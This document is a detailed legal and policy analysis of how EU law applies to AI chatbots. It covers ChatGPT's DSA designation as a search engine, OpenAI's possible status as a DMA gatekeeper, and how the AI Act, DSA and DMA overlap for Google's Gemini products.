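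Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest the classification, so the Commission probably caused most of the delay. At first the Commission was unsure how the DSA applied. In October 2025 it said that large AI models could fall under the law if another service integrated them, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. That left open the status of a chatbot that people visit directly. The Commission also had to decide whether search was a separate service or part of ChatGPT, as Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT under the DSA* notes. By December a cross-party group of EU lawmakers was asking the same question, according to MLex.

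In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to finish in the first quarter. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (Stieffatre, 2026) quotes a Commission source who already considered ChatGPT to be "like a search engine" because it can send people to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is. In April the German newspaper Handelsblatt expected a decision within days, according to *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* (Chandler, 2026), but the decision took four more months.

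The classification problem therefore explains the first part of the delay better than the last part. The United States was also pressing the EU over its digital laws, with visa bans on officials and preparations for a trade investigation, but there is no public evidence that this pressure delayed the decision.

### What makes a service a search engine

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering queries on any subject. The service must return "results in any format" that contain information related to the request.

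The Commission publicly explained its reasoning in two sentences, which appear in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It said that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. The Commission had still not published the full decision in early September, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

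*Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by Jacob Schaal and two co-authors, made a longer version of the argument six months before the designation. It relies on what the service does for its user. If someone asks which night trains run from Brussels to Vienna, a traditional search engine shows a list of links, while ChatGPT reads several pages and writes a paragraph that cites them. Both take a query and return information from the web. They differ in format, but Article 3(j) allows any format.

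Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, found support in the AI Act. In Recital 119, lawmakers wrote that a chatbot that searches "in principle, all websites", combines the results with its existing knowledge and produces a single answer may be used to provide an online search engine. A recital in a later law cannot change the DSA's definition, but it is good evidence of how the same institutions understood it.

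ChatGPT can qualify as a search engine even though some publishers block it from their sites. Lorente and Gardhouse note that Google has indexed only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and nobody doubts that Google runs a search engine. The Commission had taken a similar approach under the DMA in July 2026, when it decided that chatbots with search functions could qualify for access to Google's search data if they met that law's definition of a search engine, according to Search Engine Journal.

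The Verfassungsblog article also makes an economic argument, which is weaker. It cites research by the company TollBit in which chatbots' click-through rates were 95.7% lower than those of traditional search. Schaal and his co-authors treat this kind of harm to publishers as evidence that ChatGPT belongs in the category. But harm plays no part in designation, so the lost visits are a reason to want ChatGPT designated but do little to show that it is a search engine.

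### The argument that a chatbot is not an intermediary

Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, raises a more basic difficulty in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The DSA applies only to intermediaries, and the concept assumes that the company stays essentially neutral towards other people's content. ChatGPT writes its own text, whereas a traditional search engine points to other people's pages.

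In the train example, ChatGPT might misread two timetables and describe a connection that does not exist. No website published that false connection, so it is hard to call OpenAI an intermediary for it. Bassini accepts that a summary of other people's pages can be a search result, but doubts that this holds once the service does something closer to editing or writing. He also points out that generative AI was not yet an important source of information when lawmakers wrote the definition.

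This objection is serious, but it would also apply to established search engines. Google and Microsoft's Bing now put AI-written summaries among their search results, and those summaries can contain invented facts too. If writing an answer took a service outside Article 3(j), Google could move part of its search engine out of the DSA by replacing links with text. Search engines also never fitted the DSA's idea of an intermediary well. The law divides intermediaries into services that transmit information, store it temporarily or host it, and lawmakers did not assign search engines to any of the three. Tobias Mast of Leibniz-HBI considers the classification of ChatGPT reasonable, although he expects some of the DSA's provisions to fit it badly.

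The Commission's case is strong when ChatGPT searches the web and much weaker when it answers from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse would include those answers too, arguing that a model's parameters work somewhat like a search engine's index because both let a system find information in response to a question. They cite experiments that traced how a model retrieves certain facts. But the chatbot described in Recital 119 searches websites, which a model without web access doesn't do. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the DSA's definition of a search engine's users also poses a problem, because it refers to "indexed" information.

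The Commission did not need the broader argument, because the search feature alone had enough users to exceed the threshold. No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI by February 2026, and OpenAI's acceptance of the classification makes an early ruling less likely.

### Why not an online platform?

An online platform has to store information at its users' request and disseminate it to the public. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, adds that an exception applies if this is only a minor, ancillary feature of another service. ChatGPT handles several kinds of content, and Lorente and Gardhouse examined each of them:

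| Content | Does ChatGPT store it at the user's request? | Is it available to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Arguably, because users expect to return to earlier conversations | No |
| Answers | No, because the model produces them | No |
| Conversations shared by link | Arguably, for the user's prompts | Only to people who have the link |
| Published custom GPTs | Yes | Yes, any registered user can find them |

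Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users make by adding their own instructions and files. A teacher could publish one that helps students with chemistry, much as they might publish a video on YouTube. Custom GPTs are the strongest reason to classify ChatGPT as a platform, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many people use them. The Commission would have had to estimate the number, and OpenAI could have argued that custom GPTs are an ancillary feature. For ChatGPT search, by contrast, OpenAI had declared a number of users far above the threshold.

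Lorente and Gardhouse would have preferred to classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. The case for classifying it as a platform would be stronger if OpenAI added a public gallery of conversations. They note that Meta had already begun to let users share their chatbot conversations publicly.

The platform label might also have helped OpenAI in liability disputes. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that platforms benefit from "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability for content its users uploaded. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells someone that a local politician was convicted of fraud. If a person had posted that claim on a social network, the politician could sue that person. But no person wrote ChatGPT's sentence, so if OpenAI had the same protection as the social network, the politician might have nobody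 to sue.

The platform label alone would probably not have given OpenAI that protection. Safe harbour for hosting covers information that users provide, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers do not meet this test. But the label would have given OpenAI an argument for protection, since a platform by definition spreads other people's content. The search label does not fully settle the issue either. During negotiations on the DSA, the Council wanted to give search engines the liability protection that temporary storage services have, but its proposal for a separate category was not adopted. The Commission has not said publicly whether liability influenced its choice.

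### Does the designation cover conversation?

According to PYMNTS, the law professor Joris van Hoboken said in November 2025 that the Commission could either limit the designation to ChatGPT's search function or apply it to everything the chatbot does. The decision names "ChatGPT", but the Commission based it on the search function and counted only search users.

Stan relays a narrow reading of the designation by Politico's Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck, in which most ordinary conversation with ChatGPT falls outside the DSA.

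A voter first asks ChatGPT to name the candidates. ChatGPT searches the web and lists them with links. If it omits a candidate or relies on a fake campaign site, the error comes from the search function, and OpenAI has to assess and reduce the risk of such errors.

The voter then describes her views on housing and asks whom to vote for. ChatGPT answers without a new search and wrongly says that one candidate voted against rent controls. This second answer is more likely than the first to change her vote. But on the narrow reading, OpenAI does not have to assess that risk, because ChatGPT did not run a search for the answer.

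Vermeulen and Lemoine cautiously argue that Article 34(1) may cover the second answer. It requires a provider to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", which they say may include the chat function. Snapchat's designation also bears the name of the whole app, although the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its private messaging.

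The comparison with Snapchat only partly works. On Snapchat, friends write the private messages, separately from the company's public feed. In ChatGPT, the same model summarises search results and generates the conversational replies. If the model tends to favour one party, the bias can appear in both. OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of the search summaries without examining the model that also generates the replies.

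The narrow reading is also difficult to apply in practice. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so the narrow reading may cover the answer one voter gets but not the answer another gets to the same question. A later answer can also draw on pages that ChatGPT retrieved earlier in the conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If that share applied to questions about an election, the narrow reading would exclude 54% of answers.

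The related-systems argument is weakest for conversations that don't involve search, such as a lonely teenager's nightly chats with ChatGPT. These conversations also matter most for mental health. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require protections in the app itself, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk. Such measures would do little good if they worked only when ChatGPT searched the web.

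According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission can investigate the functionalities behind a designated service and, where applicable, "any related system". It has not said publicly whether it considers ChatGPT's conversational features a related system.

### Duties from January 2027

The European Commission's announcement gives the deadline as "by January 2027", but some press reports gave other dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) put it at the end of November, three months after the designation. PPC Land put it at the end of December, which fits the four-month period if the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the decision.

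Besides the risk assessments and audits required of every designated service, OpenAI must set up a compliance function independent of its other operations and publish reports on content moderation twice a year. Its risk assessment must cover media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility.

Some duties are harder to apply to a chatbot. Under Article 38, a designated service that recommends content must offer at least one option that does not use profiling. On a social network, this could be a feed sorted by date. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that ChatGPT could comply by letting users turn off its memory of past conversations. But ChatGPT also adapts to what a user says within a conversation. If a user mentions having diabetes and later asks for a restaurant, it may choose its sources accordingly. If that counts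 as profiling, the alternative would have to ignore everything the user had said earlier, which would make it very hard to hold a conversation.

Advertising raises a similar problem. On 24 August 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European markets. It matches them to the topic of the conversation and shows them below answers to people who use the free version or the cheap Go subscription. OpenAI's public repository of advertisements will have to include the main criteria used to target particular groups of people.

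Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish the hints because they would show whether a company had asked to advertise to people discussing symptoms or family problems. OpenAI might answer that the rule covers advertisements aimed at groups of people, whereas hints target topics. That distinction seems weak when the topic is an illness, since most people who discuss its symptoms in detail probably have it or fear that they do.

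Approved researchers have a right to internal data. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites, and it could ask the same about ChatGPT. Other researchers may collect only what is publicly accessible on the service. This will probably yield less on ChatGPT, where most conversations are private, than on a social network full of public posts.

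### Other chatbots near the threshold

No other stand-alone chatbot is publicly known to have close to 45 million EU users. The only other declared figure that appears to be available is for Duck.ai, the search company DuckDuckGo's chatbot. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* page estimates that Duck.ai had 0.6 million monthly users in June 2026, with a margin of error of about 0.6 million. Even 1.2 million would be less than 3% of the threshold.

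No comparable figures appear to exist for Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Anthropic's Claude. Any of them might have a large EU audience, but worldwide totals cannot show whether they do. The Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT suggests that other assistants that search the web also count as search engines. If so, their larger providers should already be publishing EU user numbers.

A chatbot inside a designated service can be subject to the stricter duties without reaching 45 million users itself. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, relying on X's status as a very large platform. Google's AI summaries are likewise part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023.

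In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon advises any service with search or recommendation features and a substantial EU audience to treat designation as a matter of "when". Virkkunen has said that the Commission "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". The firm's advice makes sense for an assistant with 40 million EU users but overstates the risk for one with 5 million. The Commission spent ten months on ChatGPT, but that may be a poor guide to the next case because the Commission has now answered whether a chatbot can be a search engine.

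## Testing whether an AI assistant's provider can be a gatekeeper

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper, because the DMA has its own list of services and its own numerical thresholds. That list has no category for generative AI, so for OpenAI to qualify, ChatGPT would have to fit a category that lawmakers wrote for other products and connect enough businesses with enough people.

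### Five categories an assistant might fit

In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a study for the think tank CERRE, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) compared AI agents with the DMA's ten categories. (Meta, itself a gatekeeper, was among the organisations that supported the study or gave input.) They immediately ruled out social networks, video sharing, messaging and advertising. They also ruled out cloud computing, because an agent uses computing power but does not rent it out, and were left with five categories.

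The closest match is "virtual assistant", which the Digital Markets Act defines as software that "can process demands, tasks or questions" and, in response, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". ChatGPT clearly meets the first half of this definition. It also meets the second half when it books a restaurant table through another company's app, but not when it only writes a poem.

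Lawmakers probably had voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa in mind. The Commission's 2020 proposal did not include virtual assistants, and lawmakers added them later in closed negotiations. Bostoen and Krämer give more weight to the text, which they consider broad enough to cover today's AI assistants. They expect the text to fit agents less well if agents start acting on needs they infer, without a request from the user.

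The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from an older EU law, and the wording is very close to the DSA's. In July 2025 Bostoen and Krämer thought agents were more accurately described as users of search engines than as search engines themselves. That view is harder to defend now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA without any objection from OpenAI. The DSA decision does not settle whether ChatGPT is a search engine under the DMA, but the Commission would have to explain a different answer. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to deny running a search engine after requesting the search data that Google must share with other search engines, if it made such a request.

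A web browser lets people access and interact with web content. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* describes as an AI-powered browser, easily fits this definition, although no figure for its EU users appears to be public. ChatGPT itself is not a browser just because it can use one to carry out a task.

An operating system controls the basic functions of hardware or software and lets applications run on it. This category fits ChatGPT least well today, because ChatGPT is an app or website that people open on someone else's operating system. Apple's AI features can already use an app to perform a task, but the app still runs on iOS.

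Providers of online intermediation services, such as marketplaces, have contracts with businesses and help them deal directly with consumers. When an agent visits a shop's website for a user, the agent's provider usually has no contract with the shop, so Bostoen and Krämer thought agents generally fell outside this category. OpenAI has since added apps to ChatGPT that let people browse and buy products. The companies behind those apps presumably accept OpenAI's terms, so this part of ChatGPT looks more like a marketplace or an app store.

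Bostoen and Krämer assume that the Commission can place a service in only one category. ByteDance argued that TikTok was a video-sharing service and the Commission classified it as a social network, but neither explored placing it in both categories. Under the DMA's annex, however, companies must treat parts of an integrated product as distinct services if they belong to different categories. The Commission might therefore assess ChatGPT's search function separately from its apps. Each would need 45 million end users of its own to meet the numerical test.

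The category an AI assistant falls into also determines its provider's duties as a gatekeeper. The duty to share search data does not cover virtual assistants. A gatekeeper that provides a virtual assistant must let users change default settings and must give other companies equal access to the assistant's features. Bostoen and Krämer prefer to classify AI assistants as virtual assistants and would extend the data-sharing duty to that category.

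### Who the business users would be

A law firm that buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff is not the kind of business user the DMA mainly concerns. The DMA's annex has different rules for counting business users in each category.

| Category | Business users counted each year | Would OpenAI have 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | Developers who offer an app for the assistant or make an existing app accessible through it | Unknown |
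| Search engine | Businesses with websites in the search engine's index | Almost certainly |
| Web browser | Businesses whose websites people visit with the browser, or that offer extensions people use on it | Very probably, for Atlas |
| Operating system | Developers who offer software that runs on it | No, since ChatGPT is not an operating system |
| Online intermediation | Businesses that list an item or conclude a transaction | Unknown |

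The virtual-assistant count could exclude many businesses that depend on an assistant. Suppose that 6,000 EU developers connect their apps to ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT also places orders with 50,000 other EU shops through their ordinary websites. On a literal reading of the annex, only the developers count, so ChatGPT has 6,000 business users and falls short of the threshold. Including the shops would raise the total to 56,000 and put ChatGPT over the threshold.

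Bostoen and Krämer suggest counting the shops as business users, by analogy with search engines. A bakery becomes a business user of Google Search when Google indexes its website, even if the bakery does nothing. They admit that applying this to virtual assistants takes "a bit of a leap". OpenAI could use the same comparison to argue against this, since lawmakers wrote a passive test for search engines and an active one for assistants in the same table, and a court might consider the difference deliberate. Bostoen and Krämer also recommend that the Commission take the safer option of amending the annex by delegated act before it designates anyone.

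OpenAI could contest the search-engine count as well. Bostoen and Krämer noted in 2025 that ChatGPT drew on Microsoft's Bing for web results, so OpenAI might argue that the businesses are in Microsoft's index, not its own. That argument seems weak, because it would let any company run a huge search engine and count no business users by renting an index.

Advertisers count only towards an online advertising service. Bostoen and Krämer dismissed that category for AI agents a year before OpenAI began selling advertisements in Europe. If ChatGPT qualified as a search engine or virtual assistant, its advertising business could become a second service to assess.

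### OpenAI's numbers, year by year

OpenAI easily passes the financial test. It has no stock-market listing, and The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not have one in 2026. The DMA test therefore uses its fair market value, which was reportedly $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The test uses a yearly average, and a funding round gives the value at only one point in time, but OpenAI could lose 90% of that value and still be above the €75 billion threshold. ChatGPT is also available in far more than three member states.

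For end users, the only published EU figures are those for ChatGPT search under the DSA. They cover six-month periods that straddle calendar years, so they need converting. If OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year, 2025 contains three months from the period that averaged 41.3 million users, six from the period that averaged 120.4 million and three from the period that averaged 159.1 million:

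(3 × 41.3 + 6 × 120.4 + 3 × 159.1) ÷ 12 ≈ 110 million

The same method gives rough estimates for the other years, using the early figures from The Decoder and the latest from OpenAI.

| Financial year | ChatGPT search, average monthly EU users | At least 45 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Below 20 million | No |
| 2025 | About 110 million | Yes |
| 2026 | About 177 million from January to September | Almost certainly |
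| 2027 | Not yet known | Likely, on the current trend |

If ChatGPT search counts as a search engine, the three years for the gatekeeper presumption are 2025, 2026 and 2027, so it could first apply at the end of 2027. On the ordinary timetable, OpenAI's gatekeeper duties would start in about November 2028, 22 months after ChatGPT's stricter duties under the DSA begin.

The date could be different if ChatGPT were classed as a virtual assistant. Everyone who asks it a question would count as an end user, whether or not it searches the web. OpenAI does not publish that total for the EU, but it may have passed 45 million before 2025. If it did, the number of developers would determine the date. If 2026 were the first year with 10,000 developers in the EU, the third such year would be 2028, and the duties would start in about November 2029.

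These dates are estimates because the DSA and the DMA count users differently. OpenAI warns against using its published DSA average for any other purpose. The DSA uses a six-month average, while the DMA averages over "the largest part of the financial year" and lets a company leave out an abnormal month. A service with 20 million users in the first half of a year and 60 million in the second would report 60 million under the DSA for the second half, but its average for the full year would be 40 million. The DMA's annex also calls for figures from logged-in users and, where people can use the service without logging in, a second measure that includes logged-out users.

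These differences could matter for a service near the threshold of 45 million users, but probably don't for ChatGPT search in 2025 or 2026, when the estimates are more than twice that number.

### Faster routes to designation

The Commission can act without waiting for a notification. The DMA requires it to examine at least once a year whether new companies meet the conditions for a gatekeeper, and allows it to designate gatekeepers on qualitative grounds.

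To impose the full duties early, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI already has an entrenched and durable position. Bostoen and Krämer called this "a tall order" in July 2025, because companies were still competing hard over AI agents. The reported EU audience of ChatGPT search has since more than quadrupled. That growth shows that ChatGPT is popular, but the Commission would also need evidence that users would find it hard to leave, such as data on how many users also use a rival assistant and whether users stay because ChatGPT remembers their past conversations.

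The Commission could instead predict that OpenAI will soon be entrenched and impose only some of the duties. If it opened an investigation in January 2027 and finished it in twelve months, the duties would start in July 2028. That would be only four months earlier than under the ordinary route for a search engine, but 16 months earlier for a virtual assistant that first had 10,000 developers in 2026.

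Both routes still require a listed service. As ICLE points out, the Commission cannot use a forecast of a company's future power to designate it for a product outside the ten categories.

OpenAI could also try to rebut the presumption by arguing that ChatGPT was not an important gateway, if most people used two or three assistants and businesses could reach the same customers through any of them. Bostoen and Krämer think the Commission would have to consider such arguments if the market remained open to competitors.

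### What the April 2026 review decided

The Commission consulted on AI separately as part of its first review of the DMA. The European Commission's staff document groups the concerns into five themes:

- whether AI services can work properly with operating systems and other core platform services
- whether gatekeepers favour their own AI products
- whether competitors can get the data they need to develop AI services
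- whether AI companies depend too heavily on a few cloud providers
- how regulators should cooperate when several laws apply to the same conduct

Many respondents wanted the Commission to enforce the existing rules strictly, for example by opening up operating systems to other companies' assistants. A large number wanted to change the law, and some of them proposed a new category for AI models and chatbots. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, argued that the market was competitive and that new rules would be premature.

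The European Commission proposed no amendment and promised only to "further assess" whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants. The staff document also leaves open the possibility of a market investigation into adding AI services as a new category.

The virtual-assistant category is untested. By April 2026 no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds, although some respondents wanted the Commission to designate Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. The lack of a notification for ChatGPT is hard to interpret, because OpenAI may think that ChatGPT is not a virtual assistant, that it has too few developers, or that three years have not yet passed.

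The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), a resolution adopted two days after the Commission's report, describes AI search and assistant tools as "new gateways to information, commerce and digital services". Its examples are Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Siri, the AI in WhatsApp, Amazon's Rufus and Microsoft's Copilot, all of which belong to existing gatekeepers. Parliament asked the Commission to examine how gatekeepers use such tools. It did not call for designating stand-alone providers such as OpenAI, and it advised against reopening the DMA's scope unless enforcement gaps or market changes clearly justified it.

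As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened an investigation into designating any AI assistant.

### Why a built-in assistant and a stand-alone one differ

In its questions and answers on the review, the European Commission distinguishes AI that is an "integral part" of a designated service, which the DMA already covers, from AI that is a distinct service, which needs its own designation.

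Suppose two assistants each recommend hotels to 100 million people in the EU. Google has built one into Google Search, and a company with no designated service offers the other as an app. The DMA prohibits Google from ranking its own hotel service above similar ones in the assistant's answers, but the other company can put a booking site it owns at the top of every list. A hotel that disappears from the recommendations may lose as many bookings with one assistant as with the other.

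The gap also affects gatekeepers' own products. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (Yasar, Chong and colleagues, 2023) notes that the duties do not fully cover generative AI when the gatekeeper offers it as a separate service. For example, the ranking rules for Google Search do not automatically apply to Gemini when Google offers it as its own app. Google still needs consent before it combines personal data from Search with data from any of its other services, including Gemini.

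One reason to treat established gatekeepers and newcomers differently is that a gatekeeper can place its assistant in front of people who already use its phones, search engine or messaging app, whereas a newcomer has to persuade them to try something new. The newcomer may also depend on the gatekeeper to reach those people. In the competition case over AI assistants on WhatsApp, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier access terms for up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

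ICLE adds that many of the DMA's rules target companies that run a platform and also compete with the businesses on it. A new AI company may become a gateway without owning a shop or a hotel site that it could favour.

These reasons are convincing for a small newcomer but less so for OpenAI, which already has a very large EU audience and also offers a browser, advertising and apps that sell other companies' products.

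### Whether to list generative AI

Yasar and colleagues proposed adding generative AI to the list in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They argued that a few companies had advantages in computing power, data and early entry that would probably entrench their positions. They also saw that AI companies were becoming platforms, because other businesses were building products on their models.

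A start-up might sell a legal chatbot built on OpenAI's model. If the model were a core platform service and OpenAI a gatekeeper, OpenAI could not use the data generated by the start-up and its customers to compete with the start-up, or make the start-up use OpenAI's payment service. These protections would be valuable, but the numerical test would be as hard to apply as it is to cloud services, because the start-up's customers may not know whose model they are using.

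Kirkwood (2025), in *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?*, reports that representatives of France, Germany and the Netherlands had backed the proposal. She also describes a later argument by Yasar and co-authors that a gatekeeper could still tie a generative AI product to one of its listed services, because the rule against making people sign up for one service in order to use another applies only when both are core platform services.

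Kirkwood also describes the opposing view of the legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, who thinks many of the DMA's duties suit stand-alone AI badly. A company would already have combined the data and trained its models by the time the Commission designated it, so a rule against combining data would come too late. Companies might also withhold features from Europeans. She would use existing categories, such as virtual assistants and cloud computing.

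ICLE's main concern is timing. It argues that AI companies are still trying out products and business models, and that detailed rules could discourage experiments before anyone knows where lasting power will lie. It cites the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that established companies could not simply extend their dominance to AI. It also argues that AI models have weaker network effects than social networks, because one person gains little when another starts using the same model.

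Newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could enter the market between 2022 and 2026, but their success does not show that the next newcomer will be able to displace them. Network effects could also strengthen as assistants add apps, since developers prefer the assistant with the most users and users prefer the one with the most apps. ICLE itself accepts that the DMA's logic supports extending it to AI, because authorities that wait may act only after a company is entrenched. It would prefer a separate framework for AI markets, but does not say what rules that framework should contain.

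Creating a new category would also take a long time. The Commission would first have to carry out a market investigation, which might take about 18 months, judging by the deadline for the cloud inquiry. It would then have to propose a change to the law. Parliament and the Council took 21 months to adopt the DMA. At that pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would produce a new category in about April 2030, although a short amendment might pass more quickly. By then ChatGPT could have been subject to the DMA as a search engine for well over a year. A new category would matter more for AI services that fit none of the existing ones, such as an image generator or a model sold only to developers.

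## Applying several laws to one product

OpenAI will probably not have gatekeeper duties before late 2028. Google already has the stricter duties of the DSA and the DMA, and almost certainly those of the AI Act too. It develops the Gemini models, builds them into Google Search and its phone operating system, Android, and offers Gemini as a separate app.

Google's legal duties for the same AI mistake differ depending on where it appears. Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and Gemini generates the false answer that it is safe throughout pregnancy. She might get this answer above the links in Google Search, in the Gemini app, or from the assistant on her Android phone.

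### What applies to each Google product

| | AI Act | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini model** | Basic duties for general-purpose models, and the stricter ones above 10^25 FLOP | Does not cover a model by itself | Does not list models as a core platform service |
| **AI answers in Google Search** | Rules for AI systems, such as marking generated content as artificial | Part of a very large online search engine | Part of a core platform service |
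| **Gemini app** | The same rules for AI systems | No designation | No designation, but Google needs consent to combine its data with data from core platform services |
| **Gemini on Android** | The same rules for AI systems | No designation | Android is a core platform service, so Google must give other assistants access to its features |

Google does not publish how much compute it uses to train Gemini, so the model's status under the AI Act has to be inferred. At least 33 models have passed 10^25 FLOP, so it would be surprising if a recent Gemini model had not. If Gemini is in the stricter class, Google must manage the model's systemic risks whichever product people use it in.

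The DSA adds duties only for the answer in Google Search. Google has to assess how its search engine affects public health, including through wrong medical advice in AI answers. It has no such duty for the Gemini app, where the woman could read the same sentence.

The DMA's rules on Google Search concern how Google treats other businesses. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google ranked its own services for comparing products and for finding flights, trains and lodging more favourably than rival services (*Commission Implementing Decision*, 2026). A false statement about ibuprofen does not involve favouring Google's services over those of other businesses.

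### The Android and search-data decisions

On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify how Google must comply with the DMA. In a specification proceeding, the Commission tells a gatekeeper what a duty requires in practice without accusing it of a breach. The Commission had completed only two such proceedings before, both about Apple.

The Google proceedings ended on 16 July 2026 with two binding decisions. One requires Google to give other companies' AI assistants access to Android's system features on equal terms with Gemini by June 2027 (Gizchina, *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant*, 2026). The decision covers 11 features, according to *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals* (Sweezy, 2026). Without access to a phone's built-in features, an assistant is less convenient than Gemini even if its answers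 are better.

The other decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors by the end of 2026. Search engines use records of past searches to improve their results, and Google has far more of these records than anyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that competitors will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost. The records will show the searcher's location by statistical region, typically an area of 150,000 to 800,000 people.

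Google had tried to leave out more than 90% of unique queries. Even a small search engine often receives common queries such as "weather Paris", but it may never receive one about ibuprofen, pregnancy and a rare kidney disease. Google's records of such searches would help a small engine most, but they also carry the greatest privacy risk, because an unusual query is more likely to identify the person who typed it.

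Chatbots that count as search engines can also receive the data that Google must share. OpenAI could therefore benefit even though ChatGPT search has about 186 million monthly users in the EU, because the duty depends on Google's position and competitors do not have to be small to qualify.

Both decisions make it easier for people to choose another assistant, but they don't make the answer about ibuprofen more accurate, which is a matter for the AI Act and the DSA.

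### Two meanings of systemic risk

Both the AI Act and the DSA require companies to assess "systemic risks". Article 34 of the DSA lists harms that can arise from a service, such as damage to elections or public health, but gives no general definition of the term. The wrong answer about ibuprofen fits easily under public health if many people see answers like it.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by its source as well as its effects. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

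Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. Their main objection is that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. In finance, where the concept originated, even a small bank can start a crisis. A less advanced model can likewise cause widespread harm if enough people and companies rely on it. Under the AI Act, a model can also drop out of the stricter class when better ones appear, even if its use has not changed.

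If a type of harm counted as "specific" to the most advanced models only when no other models could contribute to it, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to require only that the most advanced models have the relevant ability, even if weaker ones share it. But they conclude that the law requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models.

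Hacker and colleagues test the DSA and the AI Act on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The DSA covers hallucinations when they appear in a designated service and threaten one of the listed interests, such as an election or a person's reputation. The AI Act is harder to apply because hallucinations tend to become rarer as models improve. Their paper cites a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4, though both models are now old.

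Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a model that makes fewer mistakes could still be more dangerous if people trust it more. The older model has a hallucination rate of 40%, so if users act on 10% of its false answers, they make 4 bad decisions for every 100 answers. The newer model's rate is 29%, so it would cause more bad decisions only if users acted on more than about 14% of its false answers. Hacker and colleagues think this is possible, because advanced models write more convincingly and may cite sources that look right. They still see only a "narrow road" to treating hallucinations as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

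This example supports their criticism of the AI Act's definition. A false medical answer that reaches millions of people does the same damage whether or not an older model would have made the mistake more often. The DSA's definition is better, but it applies only within a designated service, so it does not cover the Gemini app. Hacker and colleagues also cite critics who object that the DSA's open list leaves room for political pressure and negotiation with platforms.

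The AI Act's definition works better for environmental harm, because the most advanced models tend to use the most energy. Lawmakers may also have had good reasons to limit the stricter duties to a few models, such as sparing small companies the cost. Hacker and colleagues accept this, but they want the Act to present such a limit as a policy choice, without implying that other models cannot create systemic risk.

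### When one risk assessment can count for both laws

Without a rule coordinating the AI Act and the DSA, Google might have to assess Gemini's effects in Google Search twice. The DSA's risk-management rules already apply to a model where it is built into a very large platform or search engine. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the corresponding AI Act duties therefore "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

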